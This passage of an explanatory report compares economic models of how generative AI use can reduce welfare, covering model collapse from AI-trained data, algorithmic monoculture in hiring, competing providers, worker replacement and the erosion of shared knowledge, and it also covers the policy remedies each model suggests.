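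Cai estimates that new information from today's generative AI is only 8% as good as new information from people. In a simulation using that figure, nearly all firms adopt a cheap AI, and about a quarter of them later return to human labour as the data deteriorate. But the 8% comes from experiments in which image generators trained only on their predecessors' output, which is the harshest kind of test. Cai expects the figure to differ between fields and thinks that models trained to reason may be raising it. The simulation also sets current public information to zero, which makes the right-hand side of the formula infinite, so AI data can never be better than human data, however good the AI is.

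*Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (Gans, 2024) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about question-and-answer forums. Contributors benefit when a question gets an answer, but each would prefer to let someone else write it. In Gans's model, an AI trained on the forum takes over the easy questions. A contributor who sees one of the remaining questions knows that the next person is less likely to be able to answer it, so waiting is less attractive, and people answer harder questions than before. In one example with invented numbers, contributors answer questions up to a difficulty of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 without the AI, and up to 0.27 when the AI handles everything below 0.15.

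The model shows that an AI can still get useful data when people use it instead of a forum. But the model covers only one question at a time and assumes that the forum stays in business and that answering remains as rewarding as before. Gans acknowledges that the result could reverse if contributors lost their motivation or the forum lost its revenue. Stack Overflow's fall to fewer than 1,000 questions a month suggests that these exceptions matter.

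Fresh human writing may not be enough to protect an AI either, because people pass on a chatbot's ideas in their own work. *Market Design for AI* (2026) adds that a better model makes this worse because people rely on it more, an effect it calls a "curse of precision".

### Prices and differences between people

In the collaboration game, the cost of using AI is fixed, but a company with no competitors would probably charge more than its costs. In the main example, the most profitable extra fee would be 0.25, which would halve AI use to 25%. The total benefit, including the company's profit, would be 2.5 per person, the same as without AI. But each person would earn only 2.44, and the company would keep the rest.

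The company's fee is lower than the ideal tax of 0.375, so people still use AI too much. *Generative AI and Data Quality* finds instead that a monopolist that plans ahead sets a high price, which protects the data but restricts AI use more than is good for society. The best policy is then a subsidy of about 11% at first and 3% in the long run. If AI companies competed and charged only what the AI cost them, the best policy would be a tax. One reason the two results differ is that nobody in Cai's model has a partner who suffers from poor work. A regulator would therefore need to know how much competition there is and who is harmed by bad output.

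People in the game are also identical. When people differ, a mixture of workers and AI users doesn't show that the AI has done harm, although Baumann and colleagues call such a mixture "a signature of welfare-reducing feedback". Suppose half the population finds the work easy, with a cost of 1.2 instead of 2. If b = 4.5, c_a = 1.5 and m = 0.4, those people go on working and the others use AI. Workers' earnings fall slightly, from 3.30 to 3.25, while AI users' rise from 2.50 to 2.85. The mixture is stable and quality falls with use, but average welfare rises by 0.15.

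AI can also widen differences between people. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models workers who gain skill by doing tasks themselves and gain it more slowly if they delegate them. Skilled workers also produce better data for the AI, but they ignore this benefit to others. When all new workers start with low skill, average AI use settles at 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best policy lowers it to 0.39. As in the collaboration game, the best level is well above zero. Some workers with little skill still rely entirely on AI, because they could not rebuild their skills within a career.

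The policy raises welfare by 11.8% in the long run, but by only 0.3% when the transition is included, since output falls while workers relearn their skills. If the AI learns 20 times as efficiently from each piece of data, workers left to themselves use it for almost everything, and the long-run benefit of intervention grows. Cai notes that the argument is weaker where a computer or an experiment can check the results, because an AI can then learn from outcomes instead of from skilled people.

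People may also care about more than their own payoff. In the collaboration game, workers have no reason to put in less effort when their partners use AI. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, tested how people without access to AI behave in games played for money when others in their group may consult it. Participants expected such groups to contribute less, and thought that contributing less was appropriate. Many people contribute only if they expect others to, so the possibility that a partner is using AI could cause some of the harm that the model attributes to bad output.

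### Filters, labels and limits on use

Baumann and colleagues propose better detection and auditing to stop AI-written material from entering training data unnoticed. They also propose labels that record where material came from and stay with it until training. They argue that these measures require government policy because they could add substantial costs. Developers already have some reason to filter their data, since a better model attracts customers. But a developer that paid to label its own output would also help its competitors.

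In the game, filtering reduces m. The table shows what this does in the main example.

| m | Share using AI | Value of an AI contribution | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50% | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 3.50 | 2.17 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 4.10 | 2.60 |

Halving the severity of collapse doubles the loss. A partly successful filter makes the AI more attractive, and people use it more until it is no better than before. Only a filter that brings m below 0.5 makes people better off than they were without AI. This result comes from the game's particular assumptions and is no reason to leave training data unfiltered, but it means that a filter and a limit on use would work better together.

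Even without new rules, m may be small. Snoswell, of the GenAI Lab at Queensland University of Technology, expects human and AI-generated data to accumulate side by side and people to use a variety of AI systems, both of which make collapse less likely.

Baumann and colleagues also suggest preserving human effort in valuable work, for example by requiring people to write part of it. In the main example, any rule that kept AI use between zero and 25% would leave people better off on average than either a ban or no rule. Paying people to work without AI could do the same. *Market Design for AI* proposes a step in this direction, an intermediary that would negotiate with AI companies on behalf of many creators and divide the royalties among them.

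A limit that suits one task can do harm in another. If a rule kept AI out of the low-incentive task with weak collapse, people would lose the whole gain of 1.6. A regulator would need to know which tasks people would do unaided and how quickly the AI gets worse with use, but nobody has measured how quickly any real system gets worse. The habit result makes regulation harder still, because using AI where it is harmless may encourage people to use it in tasks where it does harm. Software that made it easy to turn AI off for particular kinds of work would weaken that connection without requiring the regulator to judge each task.

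## How do these results compare with games in which the AI's quality is fixed?

In the collaboration game, AI does harm only because it gets worse as more people use it. Baumann and colleagues show that if its quality stays constant (m = 0), introducing AI either raises average welfare or leaves it unchanged. But in other games, AI can leave people worse off even if its quality stays constant, because using it changes something else, such as how hard they work or how varied their decisions are.

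### One hiring algorithm for every firm

Researchers call many firms' reliance on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". The usual worry is that one flaw will affect them all. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can worsen firms' decisions on average, even when nothing goes wrong and the algorithm is more accurate than their own staff.

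In their game, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing its highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose one candidate is good and two are poor. A recruiter has a 50% chance of ranking the good candidate first, 25% second and 25% third. For the algorithm, the chances are 60% first, 20% second and 20% third.

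| What the firms use | Chance that one of them hires the good candidate | Chance for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 81.25% | 40.6% |
| One uses a recruiter, the other the algorithm | 85% | 37.5% with the recruiter, 47.5% with the algorithm |
| Both use the algorithm | 80% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than before it existed. As with the new link in Braess's paradox, an agreement to stop using the algorithm would not last.

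Firms that share an algorithm lose a second chance to spot the good candidate. If the first firm misses that person, a second firm using the same ranking finds them only 50% of the time, while a separate recruiter would find them 62.5% of the time. If the algorithm ranks the good candidate first more than 62.5% of the time, two firms that share it do better than two firms with separate recruiters, so the problem disappears. If the figure is below about 55.6%, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better to keep its recruiter. The harm therefore occurs only when the algorithm is slightly better than people.

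Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect, if two conditions hold. The second firm must gain from a fresh ranking of equal accuracy, and also when the first firm ranks candidates less accurately. Some standard statistical models of ranking don't meet the first condition. In one of them, the Plackett–Luce model, a fresh ranking is no better than reusing the old one, so monoculture makes no difference.

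The losses in their examples are small. One case with two firms has a loss of about 4%, and in another with three firms, each firm's average benefit falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that the price of anarchy in such games is at most 2, for any number of firms and algorithms. In the example above, it is 85/80, or about 1.06. The proof starts with the candidates whom firms would hire under the best arrangement and considers two cases:

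1. In equilibrium, firms with earlier turns take candidates worth at least half of the best total. The equilibrium then achieves at least half of that total.
2. Otherwise, candidates worth more than half of the total are still available when the firms that would have hired them get their turns. Those firms could do at least that well by switching to the rankings they would use under the best arrangement. In an equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so they must already be doing as well.

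Even with a limit of 2, firms can lose half of the possible benefit. The limit also depends on two assumptions: hiring any candidate is at least as good as hiring no one, and a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. An algorithm that is biased against a group of good candidates can violate the second assumption, and if the bias can be arbitrarily strong, the loss has no upper limit. The average also leaves out the harm to an applicant whom every firm rejects for the same reason.

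### Competing providers that agree too much

In the hiring game, the firms choose whether to share an algorithm. Companies that build their own models may also converge on the same answers because their models get better. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three providers. In a version adapted for this report, 100 people have the same ambiguous question, and 60 want answer A while 40 want answer B. Each person picks a provider that gives the answer they want, or picks at random if none does. Each provider tries to attract as many people as possible.

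| What providers know about people | Error of the best single model | Answers on offer | People who get the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | Two providers give A, one gives B | 0% |
| Which of two groups of 50 each person belongs to | 30% | Both answers for the first group, only A for the second | 10% |
| Exactly what each person wants | 0% | The right answer for everyone | 0% |

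In the first row, the provider that gives B attracts 40 people. If it switched to A, it would get only a third of the 100. In the second row, 40% of the first group and 80% of the second want A. Only ten people in the second group want B, while a provider that gives A gets a third of the group, or about 17 people, so no provider offers B to that group. In general, the less popular of two answers disappears when the share of people who want it is below one divided by the number of providers. With six providers instead of three, at least one would offer B to the ten people who want it.

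Better prediction does harm here only in comparison with a market where competing providers predict less accurately. A single provider would give wrong answers to 40 people in the first case and 30 in the second, so competition helps in both. The example also assumes that people can tell which provider is right for them, which is more plausible for music than for medical advice. Jagadeesan and colleagues found similar reversals in simulations with CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures, where competing classifiers built on better image data sometimes served the simulated users less well.

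### Workers whom AI can replace

AI can also change how much effort people put into a shared project. Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Collaborating with GenAI*, study a game in which workers receive fixed shares of a joint product and a manager keeps the rest. The AI is free and its quality is fixed. Unlike in the collaboration game, the manager can use the AI to replace workers.

Their main example has two workers, each with a 30% share:

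value of product = 8 × first worker's part × second worker's part

Each part equals the square root of the effort put into it, and effort ranges from 0 to 1. Effort costs the second worker three times as much as the first. AI can't help with the first worker's part, but it contributes the equivalent of 0.2 units of effort to the second worker's part. In the table, the workers' figures are what they receive minus the cost of their effort.

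| | Value of product | First worker | Second worker | Manager | Total after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.00 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 1.60 | 2.64 |
| Workers can use AI | 3.58 | 0.38 | 1.07 | 1.43 | 2.88 |
| AI replaces the second worker | 3.58 | 0.38 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.88 |

Without AI, the second worker puts in 0.25 units of effort, because the product is worth nothing without their part. Once AI supplies a rough version of that part for free, the second worker stops working, and the manager has no reason to keep paying them.

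The product loses 0.42 in value, which Taitler and Ben-Porat treat as the harm, but the second worker saves 0.67 in effort. The AI therefore raises social welfare (value minus effort) in this example, though after the replacement the manager gets all of the gain at the workers' expense. A slightly better AI, one that did as much as 0.25 units of effort, would bring the product's value back to 4.

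In a more extreme case, Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that an AI that adds almost nothing can lead a worker to go from full effort to none. They also simulated 10,000 teams of 12, in which each part of the work multiplied the value of the others. In 70% of cases, the manager did best with a team of at least ten. But when the manager kept dropping people who did not seem worth their share, the remaining workers put in less effort and began to look dispensable too, and about 80% of the teams ended with no workers. Taitler and Ben-Porat drew the workers' shares, costs and abilities at random, so these percentages don't predict what real managers would do.

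### When shared knowledge disappears

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a slower kind of harm. A doctor needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular patient. Working through a difficult case provides both, and a little of what the doctor learns spreads to the rest of the profession. AI advice about the patient removes much of the reason to do that work, so the profession learns less.

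With invented numbers, the main equations of their model are:

net benefit = chance of being right in general × chance of being right about the case − effort^1.2 / 1.2

knowledge of the case = 1 + 4 × effort + AI's accuracy

next generation's general knowledge = 1 / (0.25 + 1 / (general knowledge now + 1,000 × effort))

A level of 1 in either kind of knowledge gives a 68% chance of being right, a level of 2 gives 84% and a level of 4 gives 95%. The 0.25 reflects changes in the world that make old knowledge out of date, and the 1,000 reflects the pooling of many people's contributions. Each person chooses the effort that maximises their own net benefit. They ignore the third equation because one person's contribution is too small to matter. The table shows the long-run results for a society that starts with plenty of general knowledge.

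| AI's accuracy | Effort compared with no AI | Right in general | Right about the case | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 100% | 95% | 76% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 94% | 80% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 7% | 91% | 85% | 0.77 |
| 1.25 | 2% | 84% | 87% | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | 62% | 89% | 0.55 |
| 1.6 | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0 |

Net benefit peaks when the AI's accuracy is just under 1. When accuracy is above about 1.52, people put in too little effort to sustain any general knowledge. The AI's advice on individual cases is still good, but Acemoglu and colleagues assume it is useless to someone without general knowledge.

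Whether knowledge can collapse in this way depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. In the example, a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by about 5%. If that reduction is above 4%, general knowledge has a tipping point below which it keeps shrinking. If it is below 4%, knowledge recovers from any level above zero, but more accurate AI still reduces knowledge, and sufficiently accurate AI still lowers welfare.

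Acemoglu and colleagues propose a policy with two phases. A regulator would first suspend AI advice so that people rebuild general knowledge, and then permanently cap its accuracy at the level that maximizes welfare. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, calls a two-phase policy necessary in general. In the paper itself, however, the suspension is unnecessary if knowledge is still above the tipping point, and it fails if knowledge is already too low to recover without AI. The calculation also includes only average welfare in the very long run, so it leaves out the cost of a suspension, however many years it lasts.

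Better pooling of knowledge always raises welfare in this model, but with diminishing returns. In the example, pooling ten times as many contributions would raise the collapse threshold from about 1.5 to 2.2. How people pool knowledge may also matter. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems trained on local or specialised data improved learning in all the settings they studied, while replacing them with one global system made some of that learning worse.

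### Objections to the knowledge model

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the generations in the model are identical and never overlap. In the model, everyone learns for the same private reason, so everyone stops at the same time. Real societies also have experienced people whose main work is to preserve knowledge and pass it on, much as grandmothers help raise children who are not their own. AI advice does not remove their reason to do this.

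This is a strong objection to the prediction of total collapse. Suppose that the AI's accuracy is 2 and that such people steadily contribute 0.1% of what the whole population contributed before AI. The long-run net benefit is then 0.53 instead of 0. That is still less than the 0.67 that people had without AI, but a contribution of about 0.5% would match it. These numbers depend on the invented example, and they assume that the supply of experts never runs out. If young doctors stop working through difficult cases, there will eventually be fewer experienced doctors.

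AI may also produce general knowledge itself. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a fixed supply of knowledge from AI, which prevents knowledge from falling to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces the total. Kallel and El Louadi reply that the supply could grow as AI improves, in which case better AI might increase general knowledge.

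They also doubt that a cap on accuracy is practical, since no company wants to make its product worse than a competitor's. They prefer better ways to pool and check human knowledge. Fetzer reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*. He argues that financial markets reward companies for predicting individuals' behaviour but not for checking and sharing knowledge, and he wants public institutions to do that work.

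### The games side by side

The AI's quality varies only in the first two rows of this table.

| Game | Who chooses | What use changes | Cost to others | Does better AI cure the problem? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration game | People choose whether to work, use AI or do nothing | The AI's quality | Partners share a worse product, and other users get a worse AI | Only if the improvement is large | Limit or tax AI use, and filter training data |
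| Forum model | Users choose the AI or the forum, and a company decides when to retrain | The forum's quality and the company's reason to retrain | The forum is less useful to those who stay | Yes, if the company keeps it up to date | Limit the time between retrainings |
| Shared hiring algorithm | Firms choose how to rank candidates | How independent firms' mistakes are | Other firms lose a second chance to find good candidates | Yes, above a certain accuracy | Keep some rankings separate |
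| Competing providers | Companies choose their answers, and users choose a company | Which answers are on offer | People with unusual needs get wrong answers | Yes if it is nearly perfect, but smaller improvements can do harm | Encourage more providers |
| Replaceable workers | Workers choose their effort, and a manager chooses the team | Effort and team size | Colleagues share a less valuable product | Yes, if it matches the effort it replaces | Change workers' shares, or promise to keep the team |
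| Knowledge model | Each generation chooses how much to learn | General knowledge | Later generations inherit less | No, beyond a certain accuracy it makes things worse | Cap accuracy, or pool knowledge better |

A more accurate AI is more valuable each time someone uses it, but it also leads people to give up something. This does no lasting harm if the AI eventually makes up for what they gave up. For example, firms with a perfect hiring algorithm don't need a second opinion. In the basic knowledge model, however, the AI never supplies general knowledge, so greater accuracy only weakens people's reason to produce it. In the collaboration game, a moderate improvement attracts more users, whose output makes the AI worse again.

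A fall in the AI's quality can also limit the harm. In the collaboration game, half the population keeps working because the AI has got worse. In the basic version of the original knowledge model, the accuracy of AI advice is constant, though Kallel and El Louadi describe it as falling when general knowledge shrinks. If it did fall, people would have more reason to learn for themselves, and general knowledge would shrink more slowly.

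### Why the models can't predict the size of a loss

Nobody has fitted any of these models to data well enough to say how large a real loss would be. Kleinberg and Raghavan's figure of 4% comes from assumed distributions of candidates' abilities and recruiters' errors. To estimate the loss in a real job market, researchers would need to know how often firms' recruiters already make the same mistakes, since a candidate wrongly rejected by one recruiter has less chance with another who looks for the same degree. Jagadeesan and colleagues used real pictures but simulated the users' choices.

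The crucial unknown in the knowledge model is how much people cut back on learning when AI gives them good advice. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams or companies that adopted AI at different times, and measuring what their members contribute to public knowledge. In such a study, a move from public forums to private chats could look like a loss of knowledge, and the data would cover only the first few years of people's response. The 4% dividing line is even harder to test, because it depends on how people behave when general knowledge has almost disappeared.
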